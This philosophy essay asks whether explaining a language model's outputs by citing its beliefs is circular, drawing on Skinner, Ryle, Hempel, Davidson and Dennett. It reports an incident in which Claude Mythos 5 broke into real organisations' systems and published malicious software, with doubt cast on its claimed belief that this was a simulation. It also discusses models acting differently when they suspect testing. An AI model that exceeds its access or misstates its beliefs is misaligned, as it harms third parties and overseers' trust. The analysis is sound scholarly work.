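# Whether attributing beliefs to language models explains their behaviour or merely restates it

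## How a belief is inferred from an output and then used to explain it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People who use or study such programs often explain what a model did by naming a belief. For example, they might say that it recommended a closed restaurant because it believed the place was still open, or that it typed the wrong command because it believed the computer ran Linux. A belief attribution is a statement that a model believes something, offered to describe, predict or explain the model's outputs. In the wide sense used here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) records, to believe something is to take it to be the case. People are not thinking about most of their beliefs at any given time, such as that they have heads or that the mug is on the desk. Philosophers argued over belief explanations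 for people and animals long before language models existed. With models, these explanations are especially open to dispute because people usually infer the belief from the same outputs that they then use it to explain.

Suppose a company has a model process a batch of customer records. A check keeps halting the job because some records are faulty. The model's instructions forbid switching off the check, though a single command would do so and let the job finish in a minute. The model leaves the check on, repairs the records it can, and reports that the job is unfinished. An observer reads the log and says the model left the check on because it believed it was being tested.

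The case is invented, but people often describe real models this way. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 "often understands when it's being tested". According to The Information, mentions of being in a test appeared more often in the output of a later Anthropic model, Mythos, than in that of its predecessors.

Set out in steps, the observer's reasoning looks like this:

1. The observer sees the output: the check stayed on.
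2. From the output the observer infers a belief. Models that take themselves to be in a test tend to keep to the rules; this one kept to the rules; so it probably took itself to be in a test.
3. The observer cites the belief to explain the output. The model kept to the rules because it took itself to be in a test.

The observer infers the belief from seeing that the model declined the shortcut, then uses the belief to explain why the model declined it. The vacuity charge is the objection that this explanation only restates the observation.

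Step 2 depends on unstated assumptions about the model's other beliefs and desires, because a single belief doesn't determine behaviour. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep the water off and would rather stay dry. Similarly, the belief that this is a test leads the model to leave the check on only if it also has something like a wish to look well behaved. If it instead wished to finish as many jobs as possible, the same belief would give it a reason to take the shortcut, since a test has no real customers to harm.

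Anthropic has published an explanation of that second sort. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that were searching for a hidden piece of information in what their instructions called a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake let them reach the open internet, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In July, Anthropic said the model had done this while believing the registry to be part of the simulation. It based this largely on the model's own text, which kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said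 it believed". It now judged the actions of Mythos 5 to be consistent with the model knowing that the internet was real. The same belief that explains restraint in the invented case was therefore used to explain an attack in the real one, and the model's actions in that attack turned out to fit the opposite belief about as well.

### Models, their text and their behaviour

How good the inference in step 2 can be depends partly on how a language model works. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could follow a given sequence x₁, …, xₙ, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software usually draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Developers first train the model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until it gives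 high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. Developers then train it further to produce answers and actions that people or automatic graders rate highly. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the same starting text can lead to different outputs because the software draws tokens at random on each run.

A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities through many layers of intermediate numbers, which are its internal activity. Researchers can record all of this activity and also change it, which nobody can do with a human brain. They often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property from these numbers. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a probe for truth. It is trained on the activity that a sentence such as "China is bigger than the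 Vatican" produces in one layer, paired with the label "true", but it never receives the sentence itself.

The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the user's messages, the results of any tools and its own earlier output. A new conversation starts without the contents of the old one unless someone has added a memory. So in the example, any sign that this particular job was a test had to be in the window. Perhaps the company had an odd name, or the faults in the records were too neat.

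Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. They generate this chain of thought token by token, like any other output, and it can affect what follows because it is in the context window. A model working as an agent alternates between such reasoning and actions. Each run that Anthropic investigated continued this way for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns in between.

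Friedman and Duede count as behaviour the moves a model makes in a conversation, broadly understood, including the text it writes, the images some models produce, and its choice and use of tools. By this standard, the behaviour in the example includes the command the model never gave, the repairs it made, its closing report and its chain of thought. If the log contains the sentence "this may be a test", the observer has a second and perhaps better piece of output to reason from, but output is a different kind of evidence from internal activity.

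### One output or a tendency

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what is cited to explain it the explanans. In the example, the explanandum is that the model left the check on. The explanans is the belief, together with the observer's unspoken assumption about how models act when they take themselves to be in a test. The terms come from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 account required that the explanans be true and contain a law of nature, and that the explanandum follow from it logically. Hardly any explanation by belief would meet this standard, but later accounts kept the distinction between explaining something and describing it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a bird guide may describe a species' appearance correctly in every detail without explaining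 anything about the bird.

Hempel and Oppenheim meant their account to cover both single events (an oar looks bent in the water on a certain afternoon) and general regularities (light refracts as it does). Belief attributions have the same two uses, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the company runs the records job a hundred times from the same starting text, and the model leaves the check on in 93 of them. Part of the reason it left the check on in run 41 is chance, so an explanation can at most show that this outcome was likely. Hempel accepted explanations of this kind. If most patients who take penicillin for a streptococcus infection recover, that fact and Jones's treatment with penicillin explain why Jones recovered, though they do not guarantee it.

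Someone else may ask why the rate is 93 in a hundred and not 40. The explanation has to be something about the model, or about the model in that situation, that holds from run to run, because luck in a single run can't explain the rate.

"It believed it was being tested" can answer either question. An observer might mean that the model's reasoning happened to become suspicious in run 41 and the rest of the run followed from that, or that the job looks like a test to this model nearly every time. Both explanations can be circular, since the observer may have inferred the belief from the same behaviour it is meant to explain. In a mixed case, the observer infers the belief from 93 runs and then uses it to explain one more.

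### What the word "belief" may stand for

How much we claim when we attribute a belief to a language model depends on what a belief is, and there are three main views. One is dispositionalism, which holds that to believe something is to have the right set of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. The dispositions that make up a belief are, roughly, tendencies to act in ways that would get you what you want if the belief were true.

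Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, as part of a rational pattern of beliefs and desires, predicts its behaviour well enough. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this view to a program in a simulated town that invited every resident to a Valentine's Day party. This behaviour is hard to make sense of without supposing that the program had the party as a goal.

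Representationalists require an internal state that carries the content "this is a test" and helps to cause the behaviour. Such a state may be easy to find in the program with the party, because its designers gave it a memory file of plain English sentences. In a language model without such a file, researchers have to look for it in the model's internal activity.

Many people would end the discussion earlier by denying that a language model believes anything. Jessica's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (January 2026) shows how that objection tends to keep people from discussing how models behave. A speaker wants to report how models make medical decisions, but the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors", but the audience objects to each, and the speaker runs out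 of time before explaining how the models decide.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief", which leaves open whether a model has real beliefs or a conscious mind. A system has a quasi-belief if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having the corresponding belief. Interpretationists would simply call this a belief, but Chalmers only stipulates what the new word means. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly uses the ordinary word "belief" for an agent's internal model of causes and effects, without taking a position on mind or consciousness.

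Chalmers also thinks that quasi-beliefs can play part of the role that beliefs play in explaining behaviour, which does not follow from the definition. Two people can agree that the model quasi-believed it was in a test and still disagree about whether this explains why the check stayed on. Calling the state a quasi-belief does not settle this question, which also arises for human beliefs. From here on, "belief" can therefore cover both beliefs and quasi-beliefs.

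### Evidence, definition, or all there is

Almost everyone agrees that observers identify a model's beliefs through its behaviour. The trouble is that "identify through" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the behaviour is evidence of the belief. The encyclopedia article on belief gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter during a video about molluscs. The daughter can tell from the remark what Kai believes, but Kai already believed it before the video and would have gone on believing it had the subject never come up. If the model's belief is like Kai's, the declined shortcut is a sign of it, though possibly a misleading one, and other signs could count for or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* explains that someone who demands behavioural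 evidence for every claim about a mind is a behaviourist only in a loose sense, because the demand implies nothing about what minds are.

Alternatively, the behaviour may define the belief. "Believes it is in a test" would then be shorthand for what the model does and would do, such as following rules it otherwise bends and remarking on the artificial set-up. A definition of this kind can still leave more to find out. A hard drive is defined by the job it does in a computer, but someone can still open one and see what it is made of and how it works. Functionalists think of belief in this way. For them, the word refers to whatever state plays a certain role in relation to the system's inputs, other states and behaviour, and that state may have an inner make-up of its own.

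A belief may also be nothing more than a tendency to behave in certain ways. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of a man named Brad. For an analytical behaviourist, calling Brad jealous means only that he is behaving jealously or would do so if provoked. His jealousy therefore can't cause his tendency to behave jealously, because it is that tendency and nothing causes itself. Braddon-Mitchell considers this the most telling objection to the view. For the model, the belief that it is in a test would be its tendency, in jobs like this one, to leave checks on and do the other things that go with that. Interpretationists may or may not go this far. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite the philosopher William Child's distinction between those who hold that having a belief consists in being open to interpretation as a believer and those who hold only that the two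 always go together.

People move between these readings without noticing because they learn the word "believe" largely by watching what others do and hearing when the word applies. It is then a short and in some ways appealing step, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from the claim that behaviour justifies attributing a belief to the claim that believing consists in the behaviour. The observer with the log may or may not have taken that step, and would describe the model in the same words either way.

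## The charge that such explanations are empty

If a model's belief that it is in a test is only a tendency to do things like leave checks on, then saying it left a check on because of that belief just means it did so because it tends to. Philosophers' stock example of this mistake comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a medical candidate says that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

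### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium makes people sleep. He replies in mock Latin that it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud and let him in. "Dormitive" means sleep-inducing and "virtue" here means power, so his answer is that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

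Most philosophers agree that "because it has a dormitive virtue" is a bad answer to why opium puts people to sleep, but they disagree about what makes it bad. Taylor sorts their complaints into four groups in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*. Many of the complaints are about circularity. Nothing explains itself, so an explanation must differ from what it explains. If opium's virtue is just the fact that people who take opium fall asleep, the virtue cannot explain that fact. Joseph Glanvill made this complaint in 1665 about the claim that fire burns because of its heat, which he called "an empty dry return to the Question".

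The candidate could answer that the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium. He would then face the complaint of mystery, because nobody has observed this thing and the only reason to believe in it is the sleep it is meant to explain. Taylor points out that anyone who avoids the complaint of circularity faces this one instead.

Other critics complain that the answer leaves out the causes. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick notes that we can say more about why opium causes sleep. It contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to receptors in the brain. Some people conclude that the chemistry alone causes sleep and the dormitive virtue contributes nothing. Michael Strevens makes the weaker claim that the answer gives too little causal detail to explain anything.

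Finally, the virtue may be too specific. On some historians' reading, Newton accepted explanations that cited a few fundamental powers but would not have accepted a power as narrow as inducing sleep. Nicolas Malebranche similarly objected to philosophers who gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening. Taylor considers excessive specificity the least important complaint, but it matters more with language models, because an observer can easily make up a new belief for every new output.

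The other complaints can also be made about the model. Explaining its behaviour by a belief is circular if the belief is just the tendency to behave that way. If the observer instead means a separate inner state but has never looked for it, the explanation relies on something unknown. Tracing the computation that led the model to decline the shortcut would give us a fuller explanation, which might not use the word "belief".

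People object much less to some other sentences about opium's power. Taylor contrasts the claim that opium reliably induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue with the claim that Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has that virtue. The second claim cites an event, her taking the opium, that is clearly distinct from her falling asleep. It also rules out other explanations, such as her having been up all night. Comparing her with someone like Sarah, who took no opium and fell asleep more slowly, helps further.

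The same contrast applies to the hundred runs of the records job. If someone asks why the model left the check on in run 41, we can answer that it tends to do so in jobs like this, which at least rules out a fluke. That answer is useless to someone who asks why it leaves the check on in 93 runs out of a hundred. Even for run 41, the explanation is weaker than the one about Laura, which is convincing mostly because we know she took opium. The equivalent for the model would be reading something in the records or instructions that looked like part of a test. An observer who has found nothing like that is in the same position as someone trying to explain Laura's sleep without knowing whether she took anything.

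Taylor does not conclude that every explanation of this form fails. Some metaphysicians who think that the basic properties of things are dispositions use such explanations seriously. Alexander Bird, for example, explains why there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium by citing uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. On Taylor's account, an explanation has to cite something that the thing being explained depends on, and the dependence has to be of a kind that suits the person asking. Citing opium's power to cause sleep meets the first condition if that power is real and underlies the pattern of people falling asleep, but if the power is just the pattern, the explanation fails whoever is asking.

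He may also fail the second condition, because doctors usually want a mechanism they can act on. Taylor compares his answer to a scene in the television comedy *Police Squad*, in which a detective asks where a rock that came through a window is from and a scientist tells him how the Earth's crust formed. Even so, the candidate's answer directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. Similarly, an observer who cites a belief suggests that we look at how the model interpreted its situation rather than at, say, a faulty tool.

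### Skinner's explanatory fictions

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that much of what people say about the causes of behaviour is no better than the candidate's answer. In *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior*, the opening part of *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argues that "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "He plays well" and "He has musical ability". Someone who explains the playing by the ability thinks they have found the cause and stops looking for it. Skinner makes fun of people who say that an ageing professor's mind is absent when he turns up in the wrong classroom, and that it is failing when his lectures become tedious. They credit his mind with whatever property would account for his latest lapse.

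Skinner's most careful example is drinking. If being thirsty is only a tendency to drink, then saying that a man drinks because he is thirsty is redundant. If thirst is an inner state that people infer but cannot observe, Skinner denies that it can explain anything. Thirst may instead be a physical condition, such as a higher concentration of the solutions in the body, which results from going without water and leads to drinking. But people seldom have direct information about this condition. They usually infer that an animal is thirsty from the fact that it drinks, and Skinner calls the resulting explanation "spurious". If they instead infer it from the fact that the animal has not drunk for a long time, they are still relying on its history.

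For the model, the chain would start with its training and the text in its context window, and end with the check staying on. The belief that it is in a test would be the middle link. Our observer inferred that belief from the check staying on, as someone might infer an animal's thirst from its drinking.

Skinner's earlier article, *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), contains a case even closer to belief. Psychologists of the time often explained what an animal had learned to do by saying that it expected food. Skinner objected that they then had to explain the expectation, which was at least as complex as the behaviour and probably harder to study. He worried that they would overlook this remaining work. We could overlook it with the model too. Once we have said that it took the job for a test, we still have to find out what in the job gave it that impression, and why it reacts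 to tests by keeping to the rules.

Skinner called such inner causes "explanatory fictions". Lazzeri (2017) explains in *The Place of Ordinary Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis* that he compared them to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Lazzeri also finds that Skinner was inconsistent, because he sometimes accepted a word like "fear" as a good name for a pattern of behaviour. For example, a man who is afraid of dead birds turns pale at the sight of one, stops eating and calls for someone to take it away. If "fear" names this pattern, it refers to something real, but it cannot also name the behaviour's inner cause.

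Skinner required independent evidence for an inner state before it could be used to explain behaviour. He accepted that early physiologists could infer nervous processes from behaviour as a theory, but not that they could use those processes to explain the same behaviour until they had other evidence. He also conceded that independent information about thirst would let us predict drinking without knowing the animal's history. In 1953 such information was rarely available for animals or people. With language models, his objection applies more strongly to an observer who has only the log than to one who also has recordings of the model's internal activity. He would still have preferred to trace the behaviour to causes outside the model, but that is a reason to do without the belief and does not show that the belief explains nothing.

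### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle also attacked hidden inner causes, but with a different argument. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes a view he calls the ghost in the machine, which holds that a hidden mental event precedes and causes every intelligent thing a body does. In one version, the intellectualist legend, acting intelligently always means first considering the right rule or proposition and then putting it into practice. A chef, for example, would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook.

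Ryle replies that considering a proposition is also something a person can do well or badly. Suppose a man dives in to save someone from drowning, and his act is intelligent because he first recalled a suitable moral rule. He could have recalled a recipe or a rule of logic instead, so choosing this one took some intelligence. According to the legend, that intelligence must come from an earlier act of considering how to choose among rules. But he could have done that well or badly too, so there must have been a still earlier act, and so on. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act before it, nobody could begin. Applying the rule leads to the same difficulty. A soldier can accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general, because he also has to see how they apply to the battle in front of him, and any further principle about how to apply them would itself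 have to be applied.

This argument has some force against explaining a language model's sensible behaviour by the sensible reasoning it wrote first. Suppose a model declines a shortcut after writing in its chain of thought, "this may be a test, so I should leave the check on". That sentence may have affected what the model did next, but the model also produced the sentence, token by token, when it could have written something irrelevant. If sensible output always needed sensible written reasoning before it, the model could never have written the first line of its reasoning. So at some point it must produce something sensible without first writing out why.

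Ryle's regress does not refute someone who says only that an inner state helped to cause the behaviour. The regress starts because the hidden event is itself a performance that can be clever or stupid. A pattern of numbers in one layer of a model need not be a performance, so nothing clever has to happen before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* takes Ryle's objections to threaten any theory on which mental words explain behaviour by naming inner processes, whether ghostly or physical. But Ryle needs a different argument against the physical theories, about how anyone could know of such processes. We tell all the time what other people believe and want, and other people correct us when we are wrong. Ryle's argument is that if "believes" named something hidden in the believer, we could never have checked whether we were right.

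Ryle argues that if boasting from vanity meant boasting because of an inner twinge, nobody else could check whether someone had boasted from vanity. He compares this to divining for water where nobody may dig a well. The comparison fits language models less well, because researchers can look inside them. But people were already saying that language models "believe" things before anyone had looked inside one for beliefs, so they can hardly have learned how to apply the word from such findings.

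Ryle himself thought that dispositions could explain behaviour. He held that a glass may break because a stone hit it and also because it was brittle, and that these are two different kinds of explanation. Brittleness is not another event that happened alongside the impact. Likewise, when we say that a man boasted from vanity, we explain his boasting as an instance of his general tendency to seek admiration. The vacuity charge is therefore only partly Ryle's. He attacked hidden causes but rejected the claim that a disposition cannot explain its own exercise. According to the encyclopedia, many of his successors, including Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, later accused Ryle himself of "explanatory vacuity". They thought that mental words can't explain behaviour if they are linked to it by definition, so they replaced the definitional links with causal ones.

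### The charge in numbered steps

We can put the charge against our observer as a dilemma that combines the circle and the mystery Taylor describes with Skinner's demand for independent evidence.

1. The observer's only ground for saying that the model believed it was in a test is that the model left the check on.
2. The belief is either nothing more than the behaviour and the tendency to produce it, or a further state of the model.
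3. If the belief is nothing more than the behaviour and the tendency, then to cite it is to cite the behaviour again, and nothing explains itself.
4. If the belief is a further state, then all the observer can say about it is that it is whatever made the model leave the check on.
5. To say that whatever made the model leave the check on made it leave the check on explains nothing.
6. So the observer has not explained why the model left the check on.

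The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 1 may be false in our example. The observer reasoned that models which believe they are being tested tend to keep to the rules. If researchers learned this by telling models they were being tested and finding that the models then kept to the rules more often, the observer has evidence from outside the log. But if people have always used rule-keeping to decide which models believed they were being tested, the generalisation is true by definition, and none of the thousands of cases that seem to support it could have turned out otherwise.

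We can grant premise 1 and suppose that the observer has only the behaviour to go on. Two well-known replies deal with the other premises.

### Hempel's receding star

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation called for a law of nature, also noticed that the thing we want to explain is sometimes an indispensable part of our evidence for what explains it. He called such explanations self-evidencing. An astronomer measures the light from a star and finds that the lines in its spectrum lie further towards the red than the same lines do in a laboratory. She infers that the star is moving away from us, and she explains the shift by the movement. At speeds far below that of light, the change in a line's wavelength, divided by the original wavelength, is roughly the star's speed divided by the speed of light:

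Δλ / λ ≈ v / c

If a hydrogen line with a wavelength of 656.3 nanometres in the laboratory appears at 656.5 in a star's light, the star is receding at about 91 kilometres per second.

The astronomer infers the star's movement from the shift that the movement causes. This would be circular only if she also offered her explanation as further evidence that the star was moving. Her case also shows why premise 4 does not follow from premise 1. Her only evidence is the shift in one line, but she can say much more about the movement than that it caused this shift. It has a direction and a speed, and it should shift another hydrogen line, at 486.1 nanometres, by about 0.15 nanometres. Similarly, an observer who has seen only that the model left the check on can mean something definite by "it believed this was a test". A model with that belief and a wish to look well behaved should follow other rules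 too, and should behave differently if something convinces it that the job is real.

Unlike Hempel, Skinner would not let an inferred state explain anything until someone had independent evidence of it. Hempel seems right, because independent evidence affects how sure we can be of an explanation, but not whether it is one. Suppose astronomers later confirm the star's movement by some other method. The movement was already shifting the light before then, and the first astronomer's explanation was already correct.

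Skinner's worry about being sure is still serious. Strong gravity at the surface of a very dense star also reddens its light, and it shifts every line by the same proportion as movement does, so the astronomer cannot tell which is responsible by measuring more lines. The observer with the log has the same problem. A model might leave the check on because it thinks it is in a test, or because its instructions forbid switching the check off and it generally follows instructions. A hundred more runs of the same job would fit both explanations equally well. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it found that Claude Mythos 5's actions also fitted the opposite of the belief Anthropic had first cited. That first explanation may have been wrong, but this would not make it empty.

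### Davidson on reasons and causes

The other reply comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). At the time, many philosophers thought that people's reasons could not cause their actions. They argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason is connected in meaning to the action it explains. Davidson defended the older view that to explain an action by a reason is to give its cause. He took a reason to consist of a wish or other favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind.

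Davidson begins from the fact that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. In one of his examples, a man poisons Charles. The man wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, but he may have acted on only one of these reasons, and he may himself be mistaken about which. To say that he did it *because* he wanted to spare Charles pain is therefore to say more than that he wanted this and did it. Davidson thought that only the notion of a cause could account for the difference.

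The same distinction applies to the model. It might register that the job looks like a test and leave the check on only because its instructions forbid switching it off. It would then have the belief and behave as the observer reported, but the observer's explanation would still be false. So it is hard to treat the explanation as a restatement of the behaviour, since a restatement would be true whenever the behaviour occurred.

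Davidson's opponents pointed out that we often explain an action by redescribing it. When a driver raises an arm, we might explain this by saying that the driver was signalling. There seems to be only one event here, with two descriptions, and an event cannot cause itself. Davidson agrees that we redescribe the action, but he notes that we often describe events by their causes. If we call an injury a burn, we redescribe it and also say what kind of thing caused it, yet the injury and its cause are still separate events. Similarly, someone who says that the model was "playing safe in a test" redescribes what it did and also makes a claim about what led to it.

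He has a short argument that a causal claim can be true by definition. Suppose that A caused B. Then A is the cause of B, so we can replace "A" with "the cause of B" and get "the cause of B caused B". This sentence is true by virtue of its meaning, yet it is about the same two events, and the first really did cause the second. How we describe the events affects whether the statement is trivial, but not whether one event caused the other.

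This counts only partly against premise 5. An observer who can describe the belief only as whatever made the model leave the check on may still be referring to a real state that had this effect, but a listener learns very little from the description. In Davidson's example, one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday another reports, on page 13, the catastrophe it caused. It is true that the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but someone who wanted to know why the houses fell down would still need to hear that there had been a hurricane.

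### Solubility and crystals

Davidson also discusses dispositions, so his essay is relevant to premise 3. He imagines someone who says that wanting to turn on the light just means being disposed to do anything one believes will turn it on. The want would then be related to flipping the switch as solubility is to dissolving. From "it is water-soluble and was placed in water" we can deduce "it dissolved". Davidson thinks that solubility still explains a little, for two reasons. We cannot make the deduction in the other direction, so we learn something when we hear that it is soluble. And even if placing it in water caused it to dissolve, it does not follow that it is water-soluble, so its solubility is additional information.

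He adds that citing a particular crystalline structure instead would give a far more interesting explanation. Solubility goes with dissolving by definition, but only experiments could show that a certain structure does. Explanations can therefore be more or less informative, which premise 3 overlooks. The observer who tells us that the model tends to leave checks on has told us a little about run 41. An observer who identified the internal state that produces this tendency, and knew from experiment what that state does, would have told us much more.

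According to Davidson, citing a want or belief is more informative than citing solubility, because no single test defines wants and beliefs. Something is water-soluble if it dissolves in water, but flipping a switch doesn't settle whether someone wanted the light on. Davidson considers other criteria equally essential, including feelings and actions that the desire gives no reason for. A guest who wants to leave a party may keep glancing at the door, though glancing doesn't help them leave. People can also usually say what they want and believe without relying on the kind of evidence others use.

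Not all of this carries over to language models. Whether they have feelings is in dispute, and what a model writes about its own beliefs is poor evidence by itself, as Anthropic admitted when it withdrew its claims about Mythos 5. The model's other behaviour, such as a remark in its closing report about the company's odd name, is the one of Davidson's further criteria that most clearly applies. Researchers can also use the model's internal activity, a criterion Davidson did not have. A belief attribution for a model can therefore have more than one test, as Davidson requires, but only if the person making it accepts that these other things count, which we take for granted with people.

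Davidson's account has a gap, which he knew about. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes an example from Davidson's later essay "Freedom to Act". A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that he lets go, but he does not do it for that reason, or even intentionally. So a belief has to cause an action in the right way, and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. Something similar could happen in the records job. The model might suspect that it is being tested and write so much about whether it is that it runs out of time before reaching the command to switch the check off. The check would have stayed on because of the belief, but not because the model was being careful in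 front of its examiners.

### Where the charge holds

One can find out whether the charge applies by asking the observer what else would be true of the model if it believed it was in a test. One observer might answer that nothing else would, because "believed" meant only that the model left the check on. The charge is correct about this observer, who has only redescribed the output. Another might say only that something inside the model must have made it leave the check on. That is probably true, but it is the event on page 5 again. A third might expect the model to take the forbidden shortcut more often once it has good evidence that the customers are real. This observer may have inferred the belief from the same log and may describe it in the same words, but has made a prediction that could turn out to be false.

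An attribution can also start out with content and lose it. Suppose someone gives the model convincing evidence that the customers are real, and it leaves the check on just as often. The observer could admit to having been wrong about the belief, or could say that the model must have seen through the evidence. If the model then takes the shortcut in the next job, the observer could say that it still believed it was in a test and saw no harm in breaking the rules there. Each of these additions might be reasonable. But an observer who always makes one, with no other grounds for it, is treating the model's belief as Skinner's speakers treat the professor's mind. "It believed it was in a test" then fits whatever the model does, so it no longer explains why the model left the check on.

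## Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Someone who says that the model left the check on because it believed it was in a test may mean that this output fits a pattern with many others, and that seeing the pattern makes the output stop being puzzling. They need not mean that an inner state caused it. Davidson told philosophers who talked this way that they had to identify the pattern they meant, as Ryle had already tried to do, because a cause and its effect also form a pattern.

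### Ryle's inference tickets

Ryle called statements about dispositions "inference tickets". Someone who accepts that a glass is brittle may infer "it broke" from "a stone hit it", much as someone with a train ticket may travel from one station to another. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (Alvarez, 2015) quotes Ryle as saying that ticket holders can "predict, retrodict, explain and modify" the thing's behaviour, where retrodicting means working out what must already have happened. Calling the glass brittle does not describe a hidden fact about it. Ryle thought that people who believe it does make the same mistake as someone who hears of a law connecting a bacterium with a disease and takes the law for a third, invisible thing.

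On Ryle's analysis, "he boasted from vanity" means that the man boasted and that his boasting fits a rule: whenever he sees a chance to win admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself only in breaking, vanity shows itself in indefinitely many ways. Ryle pointed out that Jane Austen had to follow the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through a thousand situations to convey her particular kind of pride. So we learn more from hearing that the man is vain than that he boasts, because we can also expect him to steer the conversation towards his prizes and to sulk when a colleague wins one.

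Ryle denied that a person's vanity causes their boasting. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, traces this to Ryle's assumption that a cause has to be an event that happens just before its effect. A disposition may have existed for years before the effect, so Ryle counted it as a reason why something happened and not as a cause.

G. E. M. Anscombe raised the best-known difficulty in *Intention* (1957). A man who boasts from vanity only once in his life is not a vain man, and the rule is false of him, but vanity was still his motive. Alvarez agrees, and thinks Ryle confused motives with character traits. If we say that John joined the tennis club because he is ambitious, we describe his character, whereas "he joined out of ambition" means only that he wanted to get ahead and thought joining would help. People sometimes act out of character, and nobody could have a generous character without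 first acting from generosity on particular occasions.

Alvarez proposes that words for motives name patterns that connect an aim, a belief and an action. To act from revenge, for instance, is to act to harm someone because of a harm they did, believing that the action will hurt them. A single action can fit such a pattern, and citing the motive explains the action by redescribing it. Similarly, when we say that a bird is flying south because it is migrating, we redescribe the flight rather than name a separate process that causes it. She concludes that Ryle was right to deny that motive explanations are causal, though some of his arguments were bad, and she allows that such explanations may imply that causal ones exist.

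With this repair, an observer can say that in run 41 the model believed the job was a test, without implying anything about the other 99 runs. But that single output also fits a pattern in which the model simply obeys its instructions. Telling which pattern the output belongs to requires looking at the model's other behaviour, so the wider pattern is still needed as evidence even when it is not part of what the observer means.

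### The intentional stance

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical state and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given what it believes and wants. If we throw a brick at someone, we can predict from the intentional stance that they will duck. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

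His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. This rule produces shapes that crawl across the grid and shapes that destroy them, and in principle someone could build a working computer out of such parts. The computer would need about ten trillion cells, and at a millimetre per cell the screen would be about three kilometres across. It could play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by looking for the best move on the board.

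The example is useful because nothing in the grid is hidden. Looking more closely at the cells would not reveal the chess player's wish to save its queen as something extra. Yet predicting the program's moves from that wish takes far less effort than working them out cell by cell, although the predictions can be wrong, since the program may play badly or a stray shape may drift in and break it.

### When a pattern is real

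People sometimes see patterns where there are none, so Dennett needs a test of which patterns are real. He adapts it from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If printing errors have spoiled only a few dots, sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett concludes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description more efficient than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anybody can find that description.

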